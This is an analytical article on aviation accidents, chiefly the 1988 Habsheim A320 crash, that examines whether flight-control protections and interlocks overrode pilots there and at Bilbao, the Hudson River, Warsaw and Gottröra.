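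The investigators used three sources to check how the engines responded. The flight data recorder stored fan speed and fuel flow directly. The cockpit voice recorder had picked up the engines' sound, whose frequencies depend on how fast the engines are turning. The soundtrack of a spectator's video provided the same information from outside the aircraft. All three showed the engines accelerating as soon as Asseline moved the levers. The video also captured several seconds after the recorders had stopped, when the fan speed reached at least 91 percent.

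Certification rules required an A320 in landing configuration to climb at a gradient of at least 3.2 percent, using the thrust available eight seconds after the start of a go-around. In the conditions at Habsheim, this required a fan speed of 94 percent. The aircraft hit the trees before eight seconds had passed, so the commission calculated the minimum speeds an engine would need between five and eight seconds to meet the rule. The Habsheim engines met these minimums, but an engine that met the rule could still be too slow for a pilot who had only five seconds.

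Some A320 engines had a known acceleration defect at low altitude, but the investigators found that it had not occurred at Habsheim and that the aircraft was flying much too slowly to trigger it. The manufacturer later took the engines apart at a factory near Paris, with commission members taking part. Partly burnt wood and leaves almost completely blocked the combustion chambers. The blockage explained why the engines had nearly stopped by the final impact, even though they had been accelerating before they reached the forest.

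Daniel Tenebaum, the director of French civil aviation, said applying power two seconds earlier would have prevented the crash, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pilot Error Seen as Probable Cause of French Airbus Crash* (1988). This is plausible, because the extra two seconds would have come when the engines were already close to full power. But he said this the day after the crash, before the commission had run any tests.

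### The fire

The tail touched the treetops first, then the aircraft sank slowly into the forest. The right wing broke off, spilling fuel that caught fire immediately. All 136 people on board survived the impact, but three passengers died in the fire. One was a disabled boy who seems to have remained in his seat. Another was a girl who could not undo her seat belt. The third was a woman who had reached the front exit and, the investigators believed, went back to help the girl.

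Branches blocked the front left door and the escape slides. A design error in the emergency lighting's automatic program meant that only the exit signs came on, and nobody in the cabin heard the captain's evacuation signal. The commission recorded 34 passengers in hospital, but the minister's answer to the deputy Michel Pelchat's *Question écrite n° 1219* (1988) gave 30 injured passengers and two injured crew members.

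### How the commission tested the aircraft

The day after the crash, the transport minister announced that nothing cast doubt on the aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Early Findings Hint Pilot Error in Airbus Crash*. The announcement came too early to carry much weight. Technicians had read the flight data recorder overnight, but investigators then found that eight seconds of the data were wrong, probably because of a fold in the tape or dust. The faulty stretch ended about two seconds before Asseline moved the thrust levers. Technicians cleaned and smoothed the tape and recovered all the data, and a bit-by-bit check of the last part of the flight confirmed the new reading.

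The later tests are much better evidence. Pilots in a simulator tried to pass through the same combinations of height and speed that the accident aircraft had recorded. They could not choose when they reached each one, so an A320 with abnormal drag or lift would have reached the same combinations noticeably earlier or later than the simulated aircraft.

In the closer of the two runs that the commission kept, the speed at each moment generally differed from the real aircraft's by less than a knot and the height by no more than 10 feet. The exception came about 12 seconds before it reached the trees, when the real aircraft was 2 to 3 knots slower, which the commission thought a slight disturbance in the air could explain. The pilots needed several attempts to get good runs, so the published match is closer than a typical attempt would have been.

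Test pilots also flew another A320 in the same configuration, at a safe height. On the first flight, in July 1988, it slowed from 76 to 61 metres per second while descending from 2,595 to 2,350 feet, losing about 590 feet of energy height. The accident aircraft lost about 575 feet of energy height over the same length of time, as it slowed from 80 to 63 metres per second and descended from 200 to 30 feet. The similar losses make a hidden source of drag unlikely.

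The second flight, in November, tested how the aircraft responded to the stick once alpha protection had taken over. The angle of attack increased by about 1 degree in the last two seconds, almost exactly as it had at Habsheim. This comparison is weaker because the test aircraft was lighter, slower and descending, and its pilot pulled the stick back more slowly. The test aircraft also entered alpha protection from the normal control law, whereas the accident aircraft entered it from the law that holds pitch attitude near the ground. The commission considered these differences marginal. It also acknowledged that the recorder stored most values about once a second, while an exact reconstruction would have needed them about 40 times a second.

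The investigators determined from the recorded data that the attitude law was active from about 18 seconds before the aircraft hit the trees until alpha protection took over. They also found that the additional law that gradually lowers the nose below 30 feet never came on. If it had, Asseline would have had to pull back steadily harder to keep the nose up, but the stick stayed at 6 to 7 degrees while the nose continued to rise.

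The commission concluded that the flight controls had worked as certified. It also calculated that pulling the stick back faster or earlier would not have prevented the crash unless the crew had also started the go-around sooner. Asseline, whom a French court later convicted over the deaths, continued to dispute the official account.

The investigation had some outside scrutiny. Judicial experts could attend every session, and a US delegation took part because an American company had helped build the engines. The commission also sent its draft to the crew, Air France, Airbus and the engine manufacturer. The two pilots saved their comments for the judicial authorities, so the final report lacks a detailed response from them.

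### Causes and recommendations

The commission attributed the crash to a combination of four conditions:

- The aircraft flew very low, below the height of the surrounding obstacles.
- It was very slow and still slowing down towards the maximum angle of attack.
- Its engines were at idle.
- The go-around power came late.

In July 1988, French television summarised the preliminary findings by saying that the pilots "flew too low and too slowly", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). In its final findings, the commission also blamed poor preparation, the pilots' departure from their incomplete plan, and the rush that resulted from finding the airfield late. Neither pilot had practised a go-around from idle in similar conditions. The commission also thought the holiday mood might have affected Asseline, who had two off-duty flight attendants in the cockpit and wanted to defend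 the A320 against its critics.

The commission wrote that the A320's new features may have inspired "some overconfidence" in the captain, a contributing factor that directly involved the automation. Training on older airliners taught pilots to keep a safe margin above minimum speed, and the commission doubted that they would have planned such a slow, low pass in one of those aircraft. A320 training emphasised that the computers would prevent a stall, but it may not have made clear enough how poorly an aircraft climbs at that limit. This explanation is plausible, but it is an inference about Asseline's state of mind, and the recorders can't confirm it.

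The government acted before the investigation ended. The minister told Blum that in July 1988 the government had barred airliners from air shows unless the head of civil aviation granted an exemption. The minister also disciplined both pilots.

The commission recommended that airlines keep passengers off display flights, give crews a full written safety brief, and have them inspect the site beforehand and, if possible, practise in a simulator. It also called for special training for display pilots and a clear division of tasks when two pilots of equal rank fly together. Finally, it recommended that airlines check their internal rules against the law, because Air France's 100-foot minimum had contradicted it.

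For A320 crews, the commission asked for training that made clear the aircraft's performance limits applied despite its automatic protections. It suggested studying whether to send height calls and warnings to the pilots' headsets as well as the cockpit loudspeakers. Its other technical recommendations dealt with recorder cables, cabin communications, seats and seat belts. It did not ask Airbus to change alpha protection or any other flight control law.

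## Did the computer stop the Habsheim crew from clearing the trees?

Right after the crash, both pilots blamed the engines. According to the Bureau Enquêtes-Accidents, they never questioned the flight controls during the investigation. Asseline did so later, on British television. He and his supporters have made four main claims: the engines did not respond, the computers treated the aircraft as landing, alpha protection held the nose down, and somebody altered or swapped the flight recorders.

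Mayday's *Pilot vs. Plane*, a 2010 television documentary, covers all four. It mixes acted scenes with interviews, including some with Asseline and Claude Béchet, who headed the commission. The aviation website Code7700 warns that the programme is sympathetic to Asseline, who gave its makers many interviews.

### Engine response

Asseline says he pushed the thrust levers forward and waited as the trees came closer. He also says he had tried to add thrust earlier, to level off at 100 feet, and got no response. By his account, he then pulled the levers back to idle and pushed them forward again.

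The flight data recorder stored the position of the levers every two seconds. They were at idle at 12:45:33 and at TOGA at 12:45:35. The cockpit microphone picked up the levers clicking through their notches at 12:45:34.5. Within about a second, the fuel flow to the left engine rose from 406 to 682 kilograms per hour. The sound on the cockpit tape indicated a final fan speed of 84.4 percent, consistent with the data recorder.

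The recorder could have missed an earlier push on the levers if it was very short and fell between two readings, but a longer push should have appeared. The transcript has no lever clicks between the call of 100 feet and the final push, although a small movement might not have reached a notch and so made no click.

The soundtrack of the spectator's video, the third record of engine speed, shows when the engines sped up but not when Asseline moved the levers. Measuring the delay between the two therefore requires the aircraft's own recorders. The cockpit tape is the best evidence for that delay because it holds both the clicks and the engine noise, so there is no need to match two recordings.

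Asseline also found an Airbus document about the low-altitude acceleration defect that the commission had ruled out. The recordings show acceleration from 29 to 84 percent in five seconds, which does not happen when an engine stagnates, so this explanation works only if the recordings are false.

Alpha floor would not have saved the aircraft even if it had worked below 100 feet, because the aircraft had not reached the angle of attack that triggers it by the time Asseline moved the thrust levers himself.

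### Landing mode

The second claim is that the computers lowered the aircraft's nose to land because they detected that it was 30 feet above a runway with its landing gear down and flaps extended. Mayday adds that the clump of trees that disrupted the height calls might have triggered this by briefly taking the radio altimeter reading below 30 feet.

This is partly right. The reading did drop to 24 feet for about a second, 20 seconds before the aircraft reached the forest. The commission ruled out the nose-lowering law, reasoning that the aircraft had not reached 30 feet before alpha protection took over. That reasoning applies only to the pass along the runway, not to the earlier dip.

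The dip still can't explain the crash. The nose-lowering law takes eight seconds to take full effect, so one second of it, starting from about 6 degrees nose-up, would have made a difference of about 1 degree. The computers then returned to the normal law within about two seconds. When the aircraft actually descended through 50 feet, they stored a new attitude of 6 degrees nose-up, which replaced anything left over from the dip.

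The aircraft came closer to triggering the nose-lowering law at the end of the pass. The radio altimeter read 32 feet for four seconds and first showed 30 feet at 12:45:36, about a second after alpha protection had taken over. If the aircraft had been 2 feet lower, the nose-lowering law would probably have come on. Even then, Asseline could have countered it by pulling back, and alpha protection would soon have replaced it.

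Mayday says the flight data recorder could not confirm whether the aircraft had entered landing mode. The recorder did store the height, angle of attack and stick position, and the commission used these to work out which law was active. Béchet says in the programme that he replayed the accident over a long runway at Toulouse. In the acted version of that flight, alpha protection lowers the nose. The acted scene is weaker evidence than the commission's published tests.

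### Did alpha protection withhold lift?

Asseline's most serious claim is that the elevator moved down while he was pulling the stick back. Mayday says the flight data recorder confirms this, and its narrator presents Béchet as agreeing that the computers overrode the captain to prevent a stall. Code7700 also says the aircraft "overruled his elevator inputs".

The elevator can move down without the computers having reversed the pilot's command. Under alpha protection, the computers move the elevator as needed to reach the angle of attack that the stick commands, without overshooting. The engines hang below the wing, so rising thrust tends to push the nose up, and the computers may have to lower the elevator to control how fast the nose rises. At Habsheim the angle of attack was still increasing in the last two seconds, so the aircraft was responding to Asseline's command, but slowly.

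The angle of attack reached only about 15 degrees, so the hard limit of 17.5 degrees never restricted the aircraft. The answer depends on whether the control law raised the angle too slowly, and whether another 2.5 degrees would have carried the aircraft over the forest.

The commission's flight tests show that the aircraft responded as other A320s did, but this answers only part of the question. A flight control law can work as certified and still be wrong for a particular moment. Critics cite the 2001 crash of an A320 at Bilbao, Spain, to make this point.

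The commission calculated that pulling back on the sidestick faster or earlier would not have prevented the crash. Doing so could have raised the angle of attack above 15 degrees, but it would also have added drag. The commission did not show its working, so it's hard to tell how large the margin was.

A rough estimate gives some idea. A wing this close to its maximum gains perhaps 4 percent more lift for each extra degree, so 2.5 degrees would add about 10 percent. If the aircraft had gained all of that at once and kept it for two seconds, the extra height would have been:

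Δh = ½ × 0.10g × t² = ½ × 0.98 × 2² ≈ 2 metres

The trees averaged 12 metres high, and the aircraft's last two recorded heights were 24 and 34 feet, or about 7 and 10 metres. It was therefore roughly 2 to 5 metres too low, so another 2 metres of height would have been close to enough.

But the estimate is too high, because the nose takes time to come up and the aircraft would not have had the full 10 percent for the whole two seconds. Raising the nose also lowers the tail, which was the first part to touch the trees. Another 2.5 degrees would have lowered a point 15 to 20 metres behind the centre of gravity by 0.7 to 0.9 metres. The tail would therefore have gained little more than 1 metre of height, before counting the extra drag.

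Clearing the first row of trees would not have been enough to save the aircraft. The wreckage came to rest about 270 metres into the forest, and the aircraft would have had to stay above the treetops for at least that distance. A defender of Asseline could argue that delaying contact for even a moment might have helped, because the engines were starting to accelerate the aircraft and its recorded speed rose from 112 to 114 knots in the last second. But pulling harder to gain height would have reduced the speed it needed to keep flying.

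This arithmetic suggests that the aircraft would have gained very little extra height without the protection. Given the commission's calculation as well, it was unlikely to clear the trees even then. The arithmetic can't prove that no pull on the stick would have worked, or that Airbus had chosen the best control law for this situation.

Béchet argues that the protection helped, because the aircraft settled onto the trees instead of stalling and crashing before it reached them. He is probably right that a stall would have been worse, though the aircraft might still have reached the forest. If a stall took away 20 percent of the lift, the aircraft would fall about 1 metre in one second, 4 metres in two and 9 metres in three. It would have had to stall about three seconds before the trees to hit the ground short of them, and Asseline had barely begun to pull by then. A stall in the last second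 or two would more likely have caused the aircraft to hit the forest lower down and while sinking faster. Everyone survived the actual impact, and a stall would have made that less likely.

### The flight recorders

Asseline alleges that somebody swapped the recorders and that somebody changed their contents. The evidence for a swap comes from photographs, one of which shows an employee of the French civil aviation authority carrying the recorders away from the crash site. In Mayday, a speaker who saw the recorders held by the court describes them as old, dusty and scratched, with chipped paint, and too worn for an aircraft that had just entered service.

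Asseline hired a Swiss forensic institute in Lausanne to compare photographs of the recorders. It concluded that the photographs showed different units. His supporters add that the recorders were outside the courts' control for ten days after the crash.

The institute's finding deserves some weight, but it came from comparing photographs of boxes, and differences between boxes don't show that anyone changed the data inside. According to the commission, technicians had read both tapes by the morning after the crash. Two days after the crash, Béchet played the cockpit recording to both pilots, who later helped transcribe it. Asseline might not have noticed a few missing seconds, but a forger would have had very little time to produce a convincing tape. The authorities could still have avoided much of the dispute by keeping a clearer chain of custody.

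The evidence for missing seconds comes from Ray Davis, a former head of flight recorder analysis at Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, whom British television hired to review the French work. Davis compared the air traffic control tape with the aircraft's recorder and found a difference of about four seconds in the crew's last radio exchange with the tower. By his analysis, Asseline applied full thrust nine seconds before reaching the trees, not five. A delay of nine seconds would point to a serious engine fault.

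In March 1991, Airbus published a rebuttal, arguing that Davis had matched the recordings wrongly because he misunderstood how the data recorder stored the signal for radio transmissions. This is quite plausible, because a recorder samples an on/off signal at intervals. If it samples every four seconds, for example, a transmission can appear to start up to four seconds late. Both Airbus and a television company that wanted a story had an interest in the answer.

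Davis's analysis also doesn't show when any seconds went missing. The last radio transmission was at 12:44:31, about a minute before Asseline moved the levers, and a mismatch in that exchange can't show where in the following minute a loss occurred. It would help Asseline only if the loss came after he moved the levers and before the aircraft hit the trees. Somebody would also have had to cut the same four seconds from the data recorder and the cockpit tape. The tape carries a constant 400-hertz hum from the aircraft's electrical supply, which the investigators used to set the tape's speed, and a cut would normally leave a break in the hum.

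The commission itself disclosed some of the oddities that fed suspicion, which it would have had little reason to do if it were planning a cover-up. The first reading of the data recorder contained eight faulty seconds, and the checking program left four of them out of the printout, though later readings recovered them. The software also reversed the sign of the aileron positions. Both recorders stopped soon after the aircraft touched the trees, probably because power cables broke near the landing gear, but the wreckage was too damaged for investigators to confirm this.

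A successful forgery would have been extremely difficult, which is enough for the case against tampering. Béchet overstates that case by calling tampering "physically impossible". The two recorders would have had to agree with each other, with simulations of the aircraft's performance and with a spectator's video. According to Mayday, broadcasters around the world showed the crash that same evening.

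The allegation also undermines Asseline's claim about the elevator, since the evidence that it moved down comes from the data recorder. A forger who wanted to protect the reputation of the A320's flight controls would have had a strong reason to remove that evidence.

Asseline's distrust was still understandable. Two days after the crash, the Los Angeles Times (1988) quoted Airbus official Robert Alizart as saying that official statements went "a long way toward vindicating the A-320". The prosecutor was more careful and would not completely rule out a technical failure. Béchet was himself an Air France captain. Asseline says he stopped cooperating because the press blamed the pilots every week during the investigation.

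### The trial and Asseline's later account

In 1996, prosecutors charged Asseline, Mazières, two Air France officials and the president of the flying club with involuntary manslaughter. The court convicted all five in 1997. It sentenced Asseline to six months in prison and a year's probation, and gave Mazières a suspended sentence of 12 months. Asseline planned to appeal, according to Aviation Week's *Pilot to Appeal Crash-Related Sentence*. He lost in 1998, and the appeal court increased his sentence to ten months in prison and ten months' probation.

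The verdicts add little to the technical evidence, because a pilot can be criminally responsible for flying passengers at 30 feet towards a forest even if the flight controls then respond badly. The convictions of the airline officials and the club president suggest that the court, like the commission, saw failures outside the cockpit as well.

In Mayday, Asseline still described the official account as a "big cover-up". He said he had believed he was at 100 feet because his barometric altimeter was wrong by 67 feet. He added that he could not fly by the radio altimeter's digital display, and that the cockpit was too noisy for him to hear its spoken height calls through his headset. He also said he had mistaken the forest for bushes.

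The altimeter claim is more plausible than it first seems, because the altimeter setting on this aircraft had jumped to a wrong value earlier that day when a display computer changed over. But the commission concluded that the fault did not recur before the crash. An error of 67 feet would require the pressure setting to be wrong by about 2.4 hectopascals, and both pilots had checked the setting of 984. The barometers at Habsheim were accurate to within half a hectopascal.

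Mazières also called out 100 feet at the same moment as the radio altimeter. Either his barometric altimeter agreed with it or he was reading the radio altimeter himself. If Asseline's altimeter was wrong, that would help explain why he flew so low, but it would not mean a computer had stopped him from climbing.

### Who was right in the last five seconds?

Asseline commanded full thrust about five seconds before the plane reached the trees and pulled the stick fully back in the last two or three seconds. His plan for the pass relied on alpha protection to find the maximum angle of attack, so he was not trying to exceed it.

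The engines delivered thrust as fast as their design allowed. The flight controls raised the angle of attack but did not reach the maximum in the time available. The computers arguably weakened the pilot's pitch command for a second or two, which counts as a minor override, but they did not block or reverse the climb.

The aircraft would very probably have hit the trees no matter how quickly the computers had raised the nose, and a reasonable estimate of the chance is about 90 percent. The evidence that the engines responded normally is close to conclusive, and the evidence against the landing-mode theory is almost as strong. The effect of the withheld lift is less certain, because the aircraft needed only a little more height and the commission did not publish its margin. Applying power two or three seconds earlier would have made far more difference.

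## Protections and interlocks that did not fit the moment

Alpha protection probably made no difference to the outcome at Habsheim, but in 2001 it stopped two pilots from raising the nose of an A320 just before it landed at Bilbao, Spain. The sensors gave correct readings and the computers did what Airbus had programmed them to do, but Airbus had designed the protection for a different situation.

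A computer infers whether a pilot is about to stall the aircraft, or whether the aircraft has landed, from something that usually goes with that situation, such as a fast-rising angle of attack or the load on the landing gear. It acts when the measured value crosses a threshold. The measurement can be correct even when the assumption behind the threshold is wrong. This kind of error is hard to find before an accident because the mistake is in the specification, and tests that compare the software with its specification won't reveal it. A backup computer won't help either if it follows the same rule.

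### Bilbao, 2001: gusts and a rate-of-change term

On the night of February 7, 2001, an Iberia A320 with 143 people on board approached Bilbao in turbulence, probably caused by wind blowing over the nearby mountains. *Accident of aircraft Airbus A-320-214, registration EC-HKJ, at Bilbao Airport* (2006), by the Spanish investigation agency CIAIAC, describes the landing. A pilot with 423 flying hours was at the controls, under the captain's supervision. The crew disconnected the autopilot at 400 feet.

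The trouble began at about 100 feet. In the last five seconds, a downdraft suddenly reduced the angle of attack by 5 degrees, and then a strong updraft raised it. Both the pilot flying and the captain pulled back in the downdraft. An A320's two sidesticks have no mechanical link, so the computers add their inputs unless one pilot presses a button to cancel the other's. The combined command soon exceeded 10 degrees of backward stick.

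That figure mattered because this version of the software did not rely on the measured angle of attack alone. It used an anticipated angle:

α_anticipated = α + f × (dα/dt)

Here α is the measured angle of attack and dα/dt is how fast it is changing, in degrees per second. The factor f was 0 when the stick was less than 5 degrees back, rose steadily between 5 and 10 degrees, and was 1 beyond that. When f was 1, the computers were in effect estimating the angle one second ahead. Alpha protection came on when the estimate passed 12 degrees, the threshold with full flaps.

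Suppose the measured angle is 9 degrees and rising at 4 degrees per second. If nobody pulls, the anticipated angle is also 9 degrees. If one pilot pulls the stick back 7 degrees, f, which multiplies the rate of rise, is 0.4 and the anticipated angle is 10.6 degrees, still below the threshold. If a second pilot's pull takes the total past 10 degrees, the anticipated angle is 13 degrees and the protection comes on. The captain's attempt to help may therefore have triggered the protection, which CIAIAC thought probably would not have come on if only one pilot had pulled.

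Airbus had added the rate-of-change term so that the protection would come on earlier during very aggressive manoeuvres. At Bilbao, the gusts produced much of the increase in angle of attack. The measured angle never exceeded 10 degrees, 5 degrees below the maximum the computers allowed with full flaps.

Even with the protection on, pulling the stick back should have commanded an angle of attack between 12 and 15 degrees, which would have raised the nose. But the control law also damped phugoids. A phugoid is a slow oscillation in which an aircraft held at a constant angle of attack tends to climb and slow down, then descend and speed up. To damp it, the computers reduced the angle of attack whenever the aircraft was losing speed. At about 80 feet, a shift in the wind reduced the Iberia aircraft's speed by 6 knots in one second and another 3 knots over the next three seconds. CIAIAC thought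 the computers could have responded to this loss as if it were part of a phugoid.

The elevator moved no more than 3 degrees, and the nose stayed less than 2 degrees above the horizon. To switch the protection off, the pilots would have had to push the stick forward, which few would think to do while sinking towards a runway at 20 feet per second. They would have had to push it either by 8 degrees for a fifth of a second or by half a degree for half a second.

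The captain selected TOGA below 50 feet, too late for the idling engines to help. Alpha floor did not work below 100 feet, but it would probably have applied full thrust if the wind had shifted earlier. The aircraft hit the runway slightly nose-down, with a peak load of 4.75 g, and its nose gear collapsed. Twenty-five people were injured, one seriously, apparently all during the evacuation. The damage was too expensive to repair.

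#### Would the pilots' command have been safer?

Raising the nose further would almost certainly have softened the impact. Pilots normally slow the descent this way just before touchdown, in a maneuver called the flare, and the wing was well short of its limit. At roughly 4 percent more lift per degree, another 5 degrees would have added about 20 percent, enough to reduce the descent rate by about 6 feet per second every second. The aircraft was descending at 20 feet per second, so from 50 feet it had two and a half seconds to slow down. It could not have gained all the lift at once, but halving the descent rate would have cut the vertical energy of the impact by three quarters.

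Airbus's simulations also support this. Its engineers worked out the wind from the flight recorder data, then put that wind and the stick movements into a simulator, which reproduced the accident. This match is limited evidence because the wind was derived from the same flight. It is more informative that the engineers could not reproduce the aircraft's behaviour when they ran earlier versions of the software without the rate-of-change term.

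CIAIAC noted that an earlier go-around might have avoided the hard landing, and that a smaller flap setting would have raised the protection's threshold. It also recommended that Iberia train its pilots not to use both sticks at once. But the crew had received reports of only light turbulence, and five other aircraft had landed at Bilbao without incident in the previous hour. The commission attributed the accident to the protection activating in gusts while both pilots were using their sticks, a combination the designers had not considered.

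#### How Airbus changed the software

In March 2001, Airbus issued temporary instructions for gusty approaches. Crews were to land with flaps at position 3, which raised the threshold from 12 to 14.5 degrees, and to fly at least 10 knots above the lowest speed they could normally select. If they heard a "sink rate" warning below 200 feet, they were to go around immediately.

The permanent change removed the rate-of-change term. It also made the protection easier to leave below 200 feet, where it would now switch off with the stick anywhere from neutral to 8 degrees back, as long as the angle of attack was at least 2 degrees below the threshold. This second change might not have helped at Bilbao, where the combined input was more than 10 degrees, so removing the rate-of-change term was probably what mattered. The French authorities required airlines to install the new software by December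 2002.

CIAIAC wrote that the new software kept the same level of protection against aggressive manoeuvres. This is a little surprising, because Airbus had added the term specifically for those manoeuvres. Either the term had contributed little, or Airbus gave up a little stall protection to make landings safer.

In September 1999, before the Bilbao accident, an A320 landing at St. John's, Canada, touched down short of the usable runway and hit construction barriers. Alpha protection had come on in gusts and prevented a gentle flare, although the Canadian investigators also cited optical illusions and the crew's late recognition of the danger. FlightGlobal reported that Airbus modified this control law for the second time after Bilbao.

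The damping term stayed in the software. In *Habsheim*, a discussion on a pilots' forum, Linktrained, HazelNuts39 and others (2014) debate whether it also kept the Habsheim aircraft at about 15 degrees instead of 17.5. That would explain the shortfall, but the contributors are mostly anonymous and disagree.

### The Hudson River, 2009: damping in the last seven seconds

The same kind of damping affected the captain's landing of a US Airways A320 on the Hudson River on January 15, 2009. The plane had struck a flock of Canada geese about 2,800 feet above New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. All 155 people on board survived. The NTSB's report on the accident is *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010).

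The captain began to pull back at about 100 feet, seven seconds before touchdown, and held the stick fully back for the last two seconds. Alpha protection had been active since 150 feet. At that flap setting, it allowed an angle of attack of up to 17.5 degrees, but the aircraft reached the water at only 13 to 14 degrees. An Airbus simulation confirmed that the control law had reduced the effect of the captain's inputs. The pilots' forum thread *Sully's Flare on the Hudson* (2017) attributes this to phugoid damping and raises the question of why Airbus did not phase the damping out near the surface.

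It's a reasonable question. Linktrained and colleagues give the standard approximation for how long one phugoid oscillation takes:

T = π√2 × V/g

At 125 knots, the aircraft's speed at touchdown, each oscillation between climbing and descending takes about 29 seconds, so damping it does not help a pilot who is seven seconds from the water. The damping makes sense at height, where an aircraft flying close to its maximum angle of attack could otherwise oscillate repeatedly.

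The NTSB attributed the hard touchdown mainly to low speed and did not think the weakened inputs mattered much. The captain intended to stay safely above the lowest selectable speed, but the aircraft was 15 to 19 knots below it during the last 200 feet, which left little energy for a flare. The investigators attributed the captain's difficulty maintaining speed partly to stress and workload, and did not list alpha protection as a cause or contributing factor. They credited the captain with keeping that protection available by starting the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail, soon after the bird strike. This kept the flight controls in their normal mode.

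The investigators wrote that the aircraft had delivered "maximum performance" for its weight and configuration, but also that about 3.5 degrees of angle of attack remained unused. These statements are hard to reconcile unless "maximum performance" means the most that the control law would allow. The FAA's later summary, *Airbus SAS A320-214*, says more bluntly that the protection "inhibited the flare".

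A rough calculation suggests the effect could have been noticeable. Another 3.5 degrees might have increased lift by 14 percent. If all of that extra lift had been available for the full two seconds, the descent rate would have fallen by about 9 feet per second, from 12.5 to 3.5. But the nose takes time to rise, and the extra drag would have slowed the aircraft, so the real gain would probably have been less than half that.

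Using the whole margin would also have raised the nose to 14 degrees or more. Airbus had based its ditching advice on scale-model tests, in which 11 degrees worked best, and the accident aircraft touched down at 9.5. A slightly stronger response would probably have softened the impact, but a full one might have driven the tail into the water at a worse angle.

Simulator trials also suggest that speed was the bigger problem. Pilots tried 12 times to reach the water on the shallow path that Airbus had assumed for certification, and succeeded once. In that attempt, an Airbus test pilot approached fast, levelled off a few feet above the water and let the speed fall. In the other 11 attempts, the aircraft descended at angles of 1.5 to 3.6 degrees, compared with 3.4 degrees in the accident.

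The A320 gives terrain warnings priority over its spoken low-speed warning, which may also have contributed to the low speed. That priority makes sense when a crew is about to hit a hill by mistake, but this crew was descending to the river on purpose, and 15 terrain alerts in the last 300 feet probably kept the low-speed warning silent.

The captain commanded more nose-up movement, but the aircraft delivered only part of it. This override was probably unhelpful, but it had little effect on the outcome. The NTSB recommended that A320 pilots learn how alpha protection can weaken their inputs, but it did not ask Airbus to change the control law.

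### Warsaw, 1993: an aircraft with one wheel down

An interlock is a rule that keeps a device locked until certain conditions hold. Airliners have interlocks on two devices that help the aircraft stop after landing. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings, destroying lift and pressing the wheels onto the runway. Thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Either could cause a crash if it deployed fully in flight, so the A320's computers had to establish that the aircraft was on the ground before allowing full deployment.

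On September 14, 1993, a Lufthansa A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. The official accident report, which the University of Bielefeld (1996) republished, gives the conditions that the computers applied:

| Device | Condition | When it began to work |
|---|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Both main landing gear legs compressed, or wheels on both sides turning faster than 72 knots | When the left gear touched down, 9 seconds after the right |
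| Thrust reversers | Both main landing gear legs compressed | When the left gear touched down |
| Wheel brakes | Wheels on both sides turning faster than 80 percent of a calculated reference speed | About 4 seconds after that |

Compressing a landing gear leg took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms. The pilot was landing in what seemed to be a crosswind and held one wing high, so the right gear touched down 770 metres beyond the start of the runway and the left gear not until 1,525 metres. The pilot tried the brakes soon after the first contact and, when nothing happened, asked the other pilot to help.

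The sensors were right throughout. The left leg was uncompressed, and the wheels were turning too slowly, probably because they were sliding on a layer of water. But the rule treated an aircraft rolling on one main wheel as if it were still flying.

The nine-second delay used up 755 metres of runway. The aircraft left the far end at 72 knots, continued for another 90 metres and hit an embankment. One pilot and one passenger died. Even at a weak deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, an aircraft can stop from 72 knots in about 460 metres, which is less than the distance lost to the delay. Earlier spoilers and reverse thrust would therefore very probably have kept it on the runway, or at least made the collision much slower. The wet surface would still have limited braking, but earlier spoilers would have improved it by putting more weight on the wheels.

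The crew contributed a great deal to the accident. They began the landing at about 159 knots, about 20 knots above the lowest selectable speed for the aircraft's weight. A tailwind of about 18 knots at touchdown also raised the energy the aircraft had to lose by more than a quarter. The cockpit displays could show the wind's speed and direction. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the official cause was "incorrect decisions and actions of the flight crew".

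That verdict seems somewhat harsh on the landing itself. An earlier flight had warned of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and the *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* state that the pilot added speed as the flight manual instructed. According to an engineering analysis from the University of Bielefeld, touching down on one wheel apparently followed company practice for a crosswind. Together, these two sensible procedures produced a light touchdown that the interlock did not register as a landing.

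The crew were right to command braking, but the computers blocked it for several crucial seconds. A looser rule that required only one compressed leg would also have been dangerous, because a gust could have pushed one wheel briefly onto the runway and deployed the spoilers just as the aircraft lifted off again. Designers can reduce the risk by requiring less load on each leg or combining several measurements, but with any threshold the system will sometimes respond too early or too late.

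### Gottröra, 1991: a function the airline did not know about

Unlike the Warsaw pilots, who knew that their aircraft had spoilers and reversers, the pilots of a Scandinavian Airlines (SAS) flight from Stockholm on December 27, 1991, were dealing with a function that nobody at their airline had heard of.

Their aircraft was a McDonnell Douglas MD-81, with two engines at the tail. Clear ice broke off the wings at take-off and went into both engines, damaging the fans. The engines began to surge, meaning the airflow through them repeatedly broke down. Reducing thrust can help an engine recover from a surge, while adding fuel tends to prolong the surge.

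The MD-81 had a function called automatic thrust restoration (ATR). Some airlines reduced thrust soon after take-off, and ATR restored it if an engine failed during that part of the climb. SAS did not use this procedure. According to Fear of Landing's *The Christmas Miracle*, the MD-81's operational information included ATR, but nobody mentioned it to airlines that didn't reduce thrust this way. In almost ten years, nobody had considered what ATR would do to a surging engine.

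The conditions for Automatic Thrust Restoration (ATR) were met as the aircraft climbed through about 350 feet. What followed was less of a struggle than some descriptions suggest. According to *MD81, vicinity Stockholm Arlanda Sweden, 1991*, ATR had already raised both engines to about 7 percent above take-off thrust when the pilots reduced the right engine by about 10 percent at roughly 2,000 feet. If the two percentages use the same scale, the right engine ended up only slightly below its original setting. The left engine remained above its original setting, and the pilots had not noticed that it was surging too.

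Vibration made the engine instruments difficult to read, so the crew had little chance of spotting the extra thrust. Both engines failed at about 3,200 feet, two seconds apart. The pilots landed in a field near Gottröra, where the fuselage broke into three pieces. All 129 people on board survived, according to the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-81*.

The Swedish investigators' report, SHK's *Air Traffic Accident on 27 December 1991 at Gottrora, AB county* (1993), attributes the accident mainly to the airline's inadequate procedures for removing clear ice, as summarised by the Flight Safety Foundation (1993). The contributory causes, quoted in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas DC-9-81 (MD-81) OY-KHO, Friday 27 December 1991*, were the pilots' lack of training in engine surges and the increase in power "without the pilot's knowledge".

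The pilots correctly reduced thrust on the right engine, but ATR weakened the effect. It also changed the setting on the left engine, which they had not touched. It's unclear whether the engines would have survived without ATR, because ice had already damaged both of them and a 10 percent reduction might not have been enough to stop the surging.

### The best-documented override

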